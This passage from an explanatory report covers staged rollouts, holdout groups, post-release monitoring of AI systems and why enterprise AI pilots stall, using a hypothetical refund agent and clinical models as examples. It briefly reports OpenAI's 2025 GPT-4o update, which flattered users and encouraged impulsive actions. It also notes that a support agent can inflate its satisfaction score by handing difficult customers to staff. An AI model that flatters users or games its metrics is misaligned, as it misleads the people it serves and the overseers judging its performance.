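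A later method, from *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023), sets one loss budget for the whole release. The organization chooses an acceptable chance of overspending, such as 5%, and divides it among the stages, which comes to about 1.3% each for four stages. After each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget remains and calculates the largest safe next step. The organization can save some of the budget if it expects to repair the system during the release. In 5,000 simulated releases under each of four conditions, the algorithm overspent about 1.2% of the time. It failed when the system's effect got worse at every stage, because it relied on earlier results to predict the next one. The refund agent could have this problem if fraudsters gradually learned how to trick it.

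### Rollouts of language-model systems

Published advice for language models mostly consists of simpler rules. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24 to 48 hours and reversing the change if results decline. For the retailer, that is 100 to 400 requests, so an error that occurs once in 1,000 requests would have a 67% to 90% chance of not appearing at all.

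*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank launched each version of an agent for card-delivery questions at 1% of traffic before expanding it. The bank monitors errors, transfers to staff, customer satisfaction and the share of customers who finish without help from a person. It needs both of the last two measures because an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to staff. Later versions raised satisfaction by up to 37 percentage points over a basic version that could only look up information or transfer the customer. That is good evidence for the agents, but it doesn't show how well the 1% stage catches faults.

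An organization can also restrict more than the traffic an agent receives. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting permissions and workload during the trial stage, and naming in advance the condition for stopping and who has the authority to stop. The agent must not change itself during this stage, because the organization would then be monitoring a different system from the one it tested. If the refund agent writes new rules into its memory, the retailer should freeze that memory or treat each changed version as a new candidate.

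*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds triggers for reversing a release, including data-leak alerts and unusual patterns of tool use. These can reveal a problem before it harms a customer. For example, if the agent normally opens one customer record per request and starts opening five, the retailer can stop it before it discloses anything.

### What small stages miss

A small first stage limits the damage from a common fault, but it also makes rare faults slow to appear.

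| Stage | Agent's requests per day | Wrong decisions per day if half are wrong | Average wait for a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10 | 50 days |
| 5% | 100 | 50 | 10 days |
| 20% | 400 | 200 | 2.5 days |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 1 day |
| 100% | 2,000 | 1,000 | Half a day |

If the agent gets half its decisions wrong, the retailer will notice on the first day of the 1% stage, after ten bad decisions instead of the 1,000 it would see at full rollout. But even after 50 days at 1%, the retailer has a 37% chance of never having seen an error that occurs once in 1,000 requests. If the agent is good, waiting that long also costs the retailer nearly $50,000 in mistakes the agent could have prevented. By the 3/*p* rule, four one-day stages without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 500. The retailer should therefore keep the 1% stage short, use it to find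 obvious faults, and rely on payment limits and database restrictions to guard against rare disasters.

The first users may also be unrepresentative. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a few cities can fail when it reaches the rest. The retailer would have the same problem if it started with volunteers or loyal customers, who are probably more patient and honest than average. Random selection avoids that bias, but at the 1% stage the agent would still receive only about one Spanish request a day. Fraudsters would also have little reason to study an agent they reach once in a hundred attempts.

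Comparisons between the groups can also go wrong when the new system affects the control group. Li and colleagues assume that this does not happen. But suppose the agent passes its hardest cases to the same employees who handle the control requests. They would hardly notice at 1%, but at 50% they might become slower and make more mistakes, which would make the agent look better by comparison. The retailer could avoid this by giving the control requests to a separate team. Another problem is that customers refused by the agent may try again with an employee. The retailer can reduce this by assigning whole households, instead of single requests, to one group.

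Some harm takes longer to appear than any rollout stage lasts. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began reversing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that favorable user ratings in A/B tests persuaded the company to launch it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

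Adding more users to the same A/B test would not have solved this, because people liked the flattering replies. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a 1% stage could have reached five million people. Similarly, the retailer would need a long-lasting control group to detect the loss of honest customers who accept a wrongful refusal without complaint and shop elsewhere the following year.

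### What a rollback cannot undo

A *rollback* returns users to the earlier version, but it doesn't reverse what the new one has already done. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows devices. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*), but IT staff still had to repair the crashed machines by hand (The Pragmatic Engineer, *The biggest-ever global outage*). If the first stage had covered 1% of those devices, about 80,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since added more deployment stages and checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

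The retailer can repair some of the refund agent's actions more fully than others. It can reopen a wrongful refusal and apologize if it recorded which requests the agent decided. It may recover some undeserved payments, but it can't undo the disclosure of one customer's address to another. If the agent has promised a refund but not yet paid it, the retailer must also decide whether to honor the promise. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording such compensating actions along with the reason for the rollback.

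The old version may no longer work well either. If the retailer updated the agent because the return period had changed, restoring the previous version would bring back the old rule. The retailer would do better to send requests to staff until it has fixed the new version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have given little formal attention to staged releases of models under drift.

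The retailer can make some actions reversible by designing them that way before release. Gupta and colleagues build every action tool so that the agent can safely call it twice, because a language model may repeat a request after a time-out. Without this protection, the refund agent could pay the same customer two or three times. The retailer can also hold each payment for 24 hours after telling the customer the decision. A rollback would then cancel up to a day's worth of mistaken payments, but every honest customer would wait a day longer for the money.

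## Holdout groups and monitoring after release

Once the refund agent handles all 2,000 daily requests, the retailer has no staff decisions from the same weeks to compare with the agent's. If mistakes rise, the cause could be new products or more fraud instead of the agent. People also act on a system's output, which changes the outcomes they later use to judge it.

### When success looks like error

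Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients with a certain set of symptoms, 300 would deteriorate without extra treatment, so the model gives each a risk of 30%. Doctors treat everyone above 20%, and the treatment prevents two thirds of the cases, so only 100 patients deteriorate and the model appears to have overstated the risk threefold. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will give such patients a risk of about 10%, which is below the threshold for treatment.

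| Period | Risk according to the model | Do doctors treat? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| After one retraining | 10% | No | 300 |
| After two retrainings | 30% | Yes | 100 |

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. They show that repeated retraining can settle at a stable point, where the new data produce the same model again. One condition is that a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. The hospital's cut-off violates this condition because lowering a patient's score from 21% to 19% removes the treatment altogether. The model's prediction therefore keeps switching between 30% and 10%.

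A stable model can still lead to poor decisions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the model might settle at 30%. That score would be accurate, but the patient would get milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that retraining on ordinary records is safe if nobody acts on the score.

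The distortion can be large even without retraining. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was about 40% too low, and the measured precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was about 65% too low. A hospital that relied on these figures might abandon a model because its alerts had led to effective treatment.

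Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds back the cases the model prevented. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, 100 of whom deteriorate, and prevents another 200 of them from deteriorating. Adding back those 200 cases raises the measured precision from 10% to the true 30%. But the hospital must already know how well the treatment works. It must also assume that no unrecorded factor affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, which it cannot test.

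Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves its artificial-lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without and die. After retraining on these results, the model predicts 0%. Its accuracy looks excellent throughout, even if some of the patients would have survived on the machine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) identifies conditions under which a model does harm but, after release, still separates high-risk from low-risk patients well. It also finds that a decline in this ability can be a sign of benefit. Accuracy after release is therefore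 poor evidence of a system's effect unless the organization knows what would have happened without the system.

### Keeping some cases off the system

A *holdout group* is a randomly chosen share of cases that an organization keeps off the system so it can still measure the system's effect. It is the control group of an A/B test, continued after release. The retailer could send 5% of households, or about 100 requests a day, to staff. Reviewers would check those decisions and 100 of the agent's each day. If staff get 2% wrong and the agent 1%, the holdout causes one extra mistake a day, which costs $50. After 90 days, the retailer would know the difference between the two error rates to within about 0.35 percentage points. If a wave of fraud doubled both rates, the retailer would also know that the agent had not caused the increase.

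A hospital can retrain its model using only data from a holdout group of patients, whose doctors receive no scores but can offer them the same treatments. If the hospital held out 100 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, about 30 would deteriorate, and the new model would still estimate a risk of about 30%. Withholding the scores would lead to 20 extra cases in each period, compared with 200 extra cases in every second period under ordinary retraining.

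Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout group, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress. Doctors may have left them untreated because they looked healthier than the data suggested.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing the holdout group. A random sample of individuals represents the population best. Holding out whole hospitals gives everyone in the same hospital the same care, but the chosen hospitals may be unusual, and care then depends on where a patient lives. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention that holding out whole hospitals also helps avoid contaminating the comparison, because doctors who see scores for some patients may learn what the model looks for and apply it to the others. Volunteers have at least agreed to go without the score, but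 they tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be wrong for everyone else.

How long to keep a holdout group depends on its purpose. For retraining, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues collect the held-out cases shortly before each update, when the cases are most relevant, and the model can score everyone the rest of the time. To find out whether wrongful refusals drive customers away over a year, the retailer has to hold out the same households for the whole year.

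### Choosing the size

A larger holdout group produces a better next model, but more people go without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost as

ℓ(*n*) = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*),

where *N* is the total number of cases, *n* the number held out, *k*₁ the average cost of a case without the system, and *k*₂(*n*) the average cost of a case handled by a system trained on *n* held-out cases. If the avoidable part of *k*₂ shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so that *k*₂(*n*) = *c* + *a*/*n*, the cost is lowest at

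*n* = √[*aN* / (*k*₁ − *c*)].

Suppose the refund agent uses a fraud score that the retailer retrains every 90 days, or 180,000 requests. Mistakes cost an average of $1 per request when staff decide, and would cost $0.50 with the best possible score. If *a* is $250, a score trained on 1,000 cases adds $0.25 per request. The best holdout size is then about 9,500 requests, or 105 a day. Over the 90 days, the held-out requests cost an extra $4,700 and the score's imprecision costs $4,500. Holding out 8,000 fewer requests would raise the total by about $21,500, while holding out 8,000 more would raise it by only $1,800. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise advise erring on the large side.

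The best size for a holdout group grows with the square root of *N*. A retailer with four times as many requests needs a holdout group twice as large, so the share it holds out falls by half.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. With 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, *N* is 400,000. One way of estimating the cost curve gave a best holdout size of 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% interval from about 8,100 to 12,400. Another gave 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years was nearly the same, 8,172 against 8,164, so the exact size mattered little. The researchers lacked the original patient data and estimated the learning curve from synthetic data, so a health service would have to repeat the calculation before adopting either number.

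### The objection to withholding help

A doctor who believes a score helps patients has a duty to use it, and a holdout group prevents the doctor from using it for some patients. Randomized trials usually rely on *equipoise*, genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that a holdout group for retraining lacks equipoise. If the score is known to help, there is no uncertainty, and if it doesn't help, the hospital has no reason to use it. Asking for consent would respect patients' wishes but bring back the bias of a volunteer sample.

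The main reply is that doing without a holdout group harms patients too. As the population changes, predictions get worse for everyone if the hospital never updates the score or updates it using distorted records. The group can also be small, and its members still see a doctor and have access to every treatment. The hospital can spread the burden by choosing different people for each update, but this would defeat the purpose of a year-long comparison.

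An organization can also end the holdout once it has learned whether the system works. Ending it is harder to justify when the holdout supplies data for retraining, because every update requires new undistorted data.

Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a holdout group is justified depends on the harm that withholding the score could cause. They see a case for one with SPARRA, a Scottish score that family doctors can use to identify patients at risk of an emergency admission within a year. A missing score rarely causes immediate harm there, and the score is one consideration among many. They reject a holdout group for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its predictions every 15 minutes for hospital patients who could die within hours. Withholding scores is hardest to defend in emergencies, but inaccurate scores also do the most damage there.

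But their objection holds only if the model helps, and they accept that there may be real uncertainty about this when a model is first deployed. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the Epic model before outside researchers found that it predicted sepsis poorly. A randomized comparison when those hospitals adopted it would not have withheld a proven benefit from anyone.

The objection is even weaker for the retailer. Held-out customers get the same service as before, and reviewers check all 100 requests, so the retailer can pay anyone staff wrongly refused.

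### What to watch when outcomes are late

While it waits to find out which refunds were deserved, the retailer can monitor several signals, each with its own weakness.

| Signal | Available | Possible meaning of a change | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of furniture requests | At once | The agent is getting unfamiliar cases | It may handle them perfectly well |
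| Outputs, such as the share refused | At once | The agent or its customers are behaving differently | Opposite mistakes can cancel out |
| Staff overrides | Within days | Staff disagree with the agent more often | Overrides also fall when staff stop checking |
| Complaints | Days to weeks | More wrongful refusals | Undeserved refunds cause none |
| Random audits | A day or two | The error rate has changed | Small samples react slowly |

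Only the audits measure the error rate itself. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, warn that changes in inputs and outputs relate to accuracy in highly unpredictable ways. Such a change is a good reason to audit more cases, but not enough reason to switch the agent off. Overrides are also hard to interpret. Balcarcel and colleagues note that if clinicians nearly always follow a model that seems to be getting less accurate, they may be preventing the outcomes it predicts.

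*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts, which factories have long used to separate routine fluctuation from a real change. One type, the CUSUM chart, keeps a running total of small deviations. If one error in each day's 100 audits is normal and two would be a problem, the retailer can add each day's errors to the total and subtract 1.5, resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative. At the normal rate the total keeps returning to zero, but at the higher rate it climbs by an average of half a point a day until it reaches an alarm level. A lower alarm level detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms.

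After an alarm, the retailer has to find the cause. Suppose the agent makes errors on 0.5% of ordinary requests and 5.5% of furniture requests. If furniture grows from 10% to 30% of requests, the overall error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, although the agent has not become worse at either kind. In that case, the retailer could send furniture requests to staff. If errors had doubled within each category, the retailer would look for a change that affects all requests, such as a new return period.

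Late outcomes can also make a system seem to improve when it hasn't. In June, the retailer will know about most of the mistakes from March but few of those from May. It should compare months after the same delay, for example by counting only the mistakes found within 30 days of each decision.

### How many audits the retailer needs

Suppose reviewers audit 100 randomly chosen decisions a day, and the agent's error rate rises from *p*₀ = 1% to *p*₁ = 2%. The retailer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. It needs about

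*n* = {[1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)}² ≈ 800

audits, or eight days' worth. In 800 audits, it would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. During those eight days, the agent makes 160 extra mistakes, which cost $8,000. With 400 audits a day, detection would take two days and the extra mistakes would cost $2,000, but the retailer would have to pay for 300 more audits every day, including all the days when nothing is wrong.

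The eight-day estimate holds only if the rise begins at the start of a new set of 800 audits. If it begins halfway through, the earlier audits dilute it and detection takes longer. Even if nothing changes, a test run every eight days with a 5% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm about once every 160 days.

Detecting the same rise within a small group takes much longer. Only about five of the 100 daily audits will be of Spanish requests, so it would take 160 days for them. If the retailer audits 20 Spanish requests and 80 others each day, it needs 40 days, but it must then weight the results so that Spanish requests don't count for too much in the overall error rate. Auditing only suspicious cases would find more mistakes per hour of work but would not show how common mistakes are.

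### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record systems, released its first sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 7% involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while sending alerts for 18% of all patients. These figures imply that only about one alert in eight was correct.

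Epic and the researchers had counted different things as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its alerts may have come after a doctor had already suspected an infection.

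Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the cut-off was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to reach that 60% was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. More than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the critical study.

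The new version's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Doctors saw the new version's alerts, while the old version ran silently. The researchers acknowledge that alerts could have inflated the measured accuracy, but they found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

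Other Epic models have had similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) finds lower and more variable accuracy in outside tests than in the company's own figures. Hospitals need to check such models themselves, but they have little tested guidance for doing so. Andersen and colleagues found 39 publications on methods for monitoring clinical AI, two thirds of them opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations. Only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in patient care. As late as 2026, El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence from live monitoring, and much of it came from radiology. In the studies they reviewed, monitoring was more useful when the hospital had decided who would act on a warning and how.

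### How often companies withdraw agents

In a 2026 Sinch survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, 74% said their enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent after deployment (*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*). The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the organization could not work out what had gone wrong.

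Sinch's survey also found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted success better than spending or governance did, but that finding deserves some suspicion because Sinch sells such infrastructure. The 74% also counts companies, not agents. If every agent had a 10% chance of a rollback, a company with 13 agents would have a 75% chance of at least one. Nor does the figure distinguish between withdrawing an agent for an afternoon and abandoning it for good.

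Among organizations with the most mature governance, the figure was 81%. Sinch's chief product officer attributes this to better monitoring, which finds failures sooner. That is plausible, but these organizations may also run more agents. If each agent carried the same 10% risk, running 16 agents instead of 13 would account for the whole difference. The survey is stronger evidence that companies need a working way to withdraw an agent than it is that most agents fail.

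### Approving updates in advance

When monitoring shows that a medical AI system's performance has declined, its owner may need a regulator's permission to fix it. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not allow manufacturers to modify an algorithm after approval. This prevented harmful updates but also let approved models become outdated.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve *predetermined change control plans*. A manufacturer submits with its product a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a sepsis model twice a year with the same inputs if each new version catches at least as many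 cases without more false alerts. That plan would not cover extending the model from adults to children.

A plan that approves updates in advance is reliable only if its test can detect a worse model. The hospital in the earlier example could have had its retraining approved this way. The retrained version, which estimated a 10% risk for high-risk patients, would have passed because it looks more accurate than the previous version when tested on the records of treated patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that rules allowing updates without fresh approval could let this bias go unnoticed. The plan should therefore specify which patients supply the training and test data, and include a holdout group where that is ethically acceptable.

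The retailer's head of customer service could likewise approve future updates to the fraud score in advance, provided each one passes a fixed test on held-out requests. Raising the agent's payment limit would still require a new go/no-go decision.

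## Why pilots stall

The retailer's criteria sheet requires a decision by April 18. Many organizations set no such date, and their pilots continue for months without anyone releasing or stopping the system. Neither of the two widely quoted failure rates for AI pilots, 88% and 95%, measures how many pilots fail.

### What the well-known figures count

The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project that asked organizations about generative AI. Sixty percent had evaluated a tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had one that users or executives credited with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% therefore includes the 80% of organizations that never piloted such a tool. Of those that did, one in four succeeded. About four in five organizations that piloted general chatbots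 such as ChatGPT went on to deploy them.

Even the one-in-four figure is very uncertain. If the percentages describe the 52 organizations interviewed, about ten ran a pilot and about three succeeded. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. The definition of success also seems to vary within the report, because tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built internally about 33%, and any average of those two rates would be higher than one in four. Challapally and colleagues measured financial returns six months after the pilot, which they acknowledge may be too soon for complex systems. The report's own summary described the 5% as a share of pilots, and Fortune (2025) then reported that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth.

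Deloitte found in its 2026 report *State of AI in the Enterprise* that 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production. The News International changed this to a different claim in its headline, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026). The average respondent could have moved as few as 10% of their pilots, if the successful quarter moved exactly 40% and everyone else none, or almost 55%, if that quarter moved all of theirs and everyone else just under 40%. Many pilots were probably still running, since 54% of respondents expected to reach the 40% level within three to six months.

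The 88% figure dates from 2024, so it is older than it looks. In April of that year, the research firm IDC asked organizations about their generative-AI *proofs of concept*, small trials of whether an idea works. *EMEA Leaders in the Age of AI Everywhere* (Carosella, Siviero and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa averaged 40 proofs of concept in the previous 12 months, leading to five launches. The European and Middle Eastern edition of Lenovo's *CIO Playbook 2025* (2025), which IDC researched, reports 41 proofs of concept and five launches. Its footnote cites IDC's 2024 survey, not the survey of 620 people that IDC ran for the playbook. Lenovo's Asia/Pacific edition reports 23 and three, citing the same source.

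SoftwareSeni's *Why 88 to 95 Percent of Enterprise AI Pilots Never Reach Production* quotes a worldwide count of 33 prototypes and four production models, which means 88% had not launched. Forte Group's *From 33 prototypes to 4 production models* attributes the count to a 2025 survey of nearly 3,000 people. The playbook had 2,920 respondents, but its regional footnotes suggest that the worldwide count also dates from 2024. CIO&Leader's headline, *88% of AI projects never leave the lab*, changes generative AI trials to AI projects in general and "not launched yet" to "never".

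Challapally and colleagues report that large companies took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. If a company starts 40 trials at an even pace over a year and each needs nine months, only the ten started in the first three months can have launched by the end of the year. Five launches would then be an eighth of all the trials, but half of those that had had enough time. IDC's *Time to Make the AI Pivot* (2024) put the typical company's launches at fewer than six "so far" and called the wave of experiments a necessary step.

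A year later, the same sponsor and research firm reported a very different figure, when Lenovo announced that 46% of proofs of concept had progressed into production. In ITdaily's *From test to production and a love of hybrid*, an IDC analyst says that companies were starting fewer trials and thinking more carefully about what to test. They had not necessarily become four times better at deployment, because running fewer trials raises the conversion rate even if the number of launches stays the same. A company that launches five systems a year has a conversion rate of 12.5% if it tries 40 ideas and 45% if it tries 11.

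In a 2026 survey by Jitterbit, which sells software for connecting business systems, only 2.5% of respondents described the return on their AI automation projects as negative or a failure, while 78% reported moderate or high value. But each respondent gave one answer for all of their company's projects, so someone who had abandoned eight pilots and profited from two could truthfully have answered "high value". The most common answer, "moderate value", meant greater efficiency without the full financial return, so many of these companies might still count among MIT's 95%. The respondents were also IT decision-makers, who may have been judging projects they chose themselves.

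| Source and figure | Who answered | What the percentage counts | Commercial or other interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues: 95% | 52 organizations in interviews, plus 153 leaders surveyed at conferences | Organizations without a successful task-specific tool | NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, which the report recommends |
| Deloitte: 25% | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, August–September 2025 | Respondents who had moved at least 40% of pilots into production | Sells AI consulting |
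| Carosella and colleagues: 88% | 220 respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, April 2024 | Generative-AI trials from the past year that had not led to a launch | IDC sells research and advice; Lenovo, which spread the figure, sells AI hardware |
| Lenovo: 46% | 3,120 IT and business decision-makers, September–October 2025 | Proofs of concept that had reached production | Sells AI hardware |
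| Jitterbit: 2.5% | 1,501 IT decision-makers in the US, UK and Brazil whose companies already used AI | Respondents who reported a negative return or failure | Sells integration software and agents |

Across the surveys, roughly a tenth to a half of pilots had reached production by the time of the survey, and the higher estimates tend to be more recent. These figures don't give a failure rate, because none of the surveys followed the remaining pilots to see what became of them. Even figures from the same research firm can seem to conflict. In a report for the computer maker Dell, IDC said that one in five AI projects in Asia/Pacific fails, while its count for Lenovo in that region was three launches from 23 trials. Both could be right if most of the other 20 trials were still running, or if companies didn't count an abandoned trial as a failed project.

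### Three outcomes that look the same in a survey

When a pilot doesn't lead to release, the organization may have rightly stopped a weak system or wrongly held back a good one. The pilot may also have been incapable of showing whether the system was good. All three cases lower the share of pilots that reach production equally, so that figure can't be used to tell them apart.

A company that pilots 40 systems, five of them good, and releases only those five has a conversion rate of 12.5%. A second company that pilots ten systems, three of them good, and releases those three along with two bad ones has a rate of 50%. If a good system gains $90,000 over 90 days and a bad one loses $180,000, as in the retailer's earlier example, the first company gains $450,000 and the second loses $90,000. The first company recovers the cost of its pilots within 90 days as long as they cost less than $11,250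 each.

A company that released everything it tried would not be using its pilots to make decisions. Low conversion can also occur when users are satisfied. The Asia/Pacific playbook that reports three launches from 23 trials includes a separate survey in which 94% of companies using AI said it met their expectations.

The third outcome is a waste. If the retailer had tested its agent on only 200 requests, it would have had too few to decide reliably whether the agent was better than staff. It would have expected two mistakes from a good agent and four from one that was no better than staff. But the agent that was no better would have had a 24% chance of making two or fewer, and the good one a 14% chance of making four or more.

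### What the evidence on causes is worth

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) says that nobody now disputes that the causes of failure are organizational, not technical. The evidence is weaker than this consensus suggests, because most of it is people's opinions about why projects stalled, and these depend on whom researchers ask. In 2024, the research organization RAND published interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers, who most often blamed misunderstandings about what problem the AI was supposed to solve. They may well be right, but they were partly judging their managers. When Challapally and colleagues asked executives and users to rate obstacles, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concern about output quality came second. The second is at least partly a technical complaint, even though the same report plays down model quality as a cause.

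Young also separates three figures that people often combine. The first is MIT's 95%. The second is from S&P Global Market Intelligence, which reported that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The third is a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner published no calculation for this forecast. None of the three figures measures how many of the abandoned systems were any good.

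### Pilots that cannot settle the question

An organization that hasn't agreed on a measure of success can't use a pilot's results to decide whether to release the system. In Jitterbit's survey, 30% of respondents named difficulty in proving a return or defining a use case among their main obstacles to production. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals, though a firm that dropped one project out of 50 would count.

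A procurement executive at a drug company told Challapally and colleagues that it was hard to justify a tool that might get equipment to scientists faster but would not directly raise revenue or cut measurable costs. Such a tool could still be worth buying. Before the pilot, the company could decide how much a day saved is worth and record delivery times, then record them again during the pilot. Otherwise the pilot is likely to end with some favorable comments, which users might also give a tool that was pleasant but didn't help them.

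A pilot on unusually clean data can produce a clear result that doesn't show how the system will perform in production. The News International describes typical trials as having carefully managed data, few users, and specialists on hand to catch errors, while a company's ordinary records are fragmented, out of date and subject to access restrictions. Stanford's silent run is stronger evidence, because all twelve models did worse on live data than on stored data.

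A team that doesn't investigate the decline may abandon a system it could have fixed. Suppose the refund agent gets 1% of tidy requests wrong but 4% of real ones, because many real orders lack a delivery date. The retailer would be right not to release it in that state. But if the engineers could fill in the missing dates from the courier's records, the retailer would lose a good agent by abandoning the project. It would have been easy to give up on the Toronto kidney model, which failed because of a file format.

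### Good systems that nobody releases

Software that works tends to stall when it isn't connected to existing systems. During a pilot, an engineer can copy the day's orders into a file for a refund agent each morning. In production, the agent needs live access to orders and payments, and somebody has to build that connection and keep it secure. One executive told Challapally and colleagues in an interview that nobody would use a tool that didn't connect to the company's customer database and internal systems.

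In Jitterbit's survey, 32% of respondents named older systems as a main obstacle to production. Jitterbit sells a remedy for this problem, so its broader claims need care. It says nearly two thirds of companies struggle with integration when they try to automate whole processes, but it appears to have added the 33.5% who named older systems to the 30.2% who named data trapped in separate departments. Respondents could choose both, so the true share might be little more than a third.

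The most common answer, from 38.5% of respondents, was security, governance and privacy. This can be a good reason to stop. If the only available connection would let the refund agent read every customer's records, the retailer should hold the agent back until engineers can restrict its access, however accurate its decisions are.

Other systems wait because nobody has the authority or money to release them. Thirty percent of Jitterbit's respondents named a lack of direction from leadership, and IDC lists poor coordination between IT and business departments among the most frequently cited reasons for low success rates. For example, an innovation team might pay for the refund agent's pilot while customer service has no budget to run it afterwards. The agent then goes unreleased even though nobody has rejected it, and staff continue to make 40 mistakes a day.

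Delay costs money even if the system is eventually released. A good refund agent saves the retailer about $750 a day after running costs, so releasing it after nine months instead of three would lose the retailer about $135,000 in savings. Challapally and colleagues report that the best-performing mid-sized companies took an average of 90 days, while large enterprises took about nine months. But large companies may have more systems to connect and more to lose from a bad release, so the gap doesn't prove that they are indecisive.

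### Costs and benefits that a small trial hides

The staff time needed to check an AI system's suggestions is easy to overlook in a pilot but substantial in production. Suppose an employee needs two minutes to decide a refund alone and a minute and a half to check the agent's suggestion properly. In a pilot with 100 requests a day, checking takes two and a half hours, and the project team may do it without recording the time. With the full 2,000 requests a day, checking takes 50 hours, compared with 67 hours for deciding the refunds without the agent. A budget that assumed no staff work would be short by those 50 hours every day.

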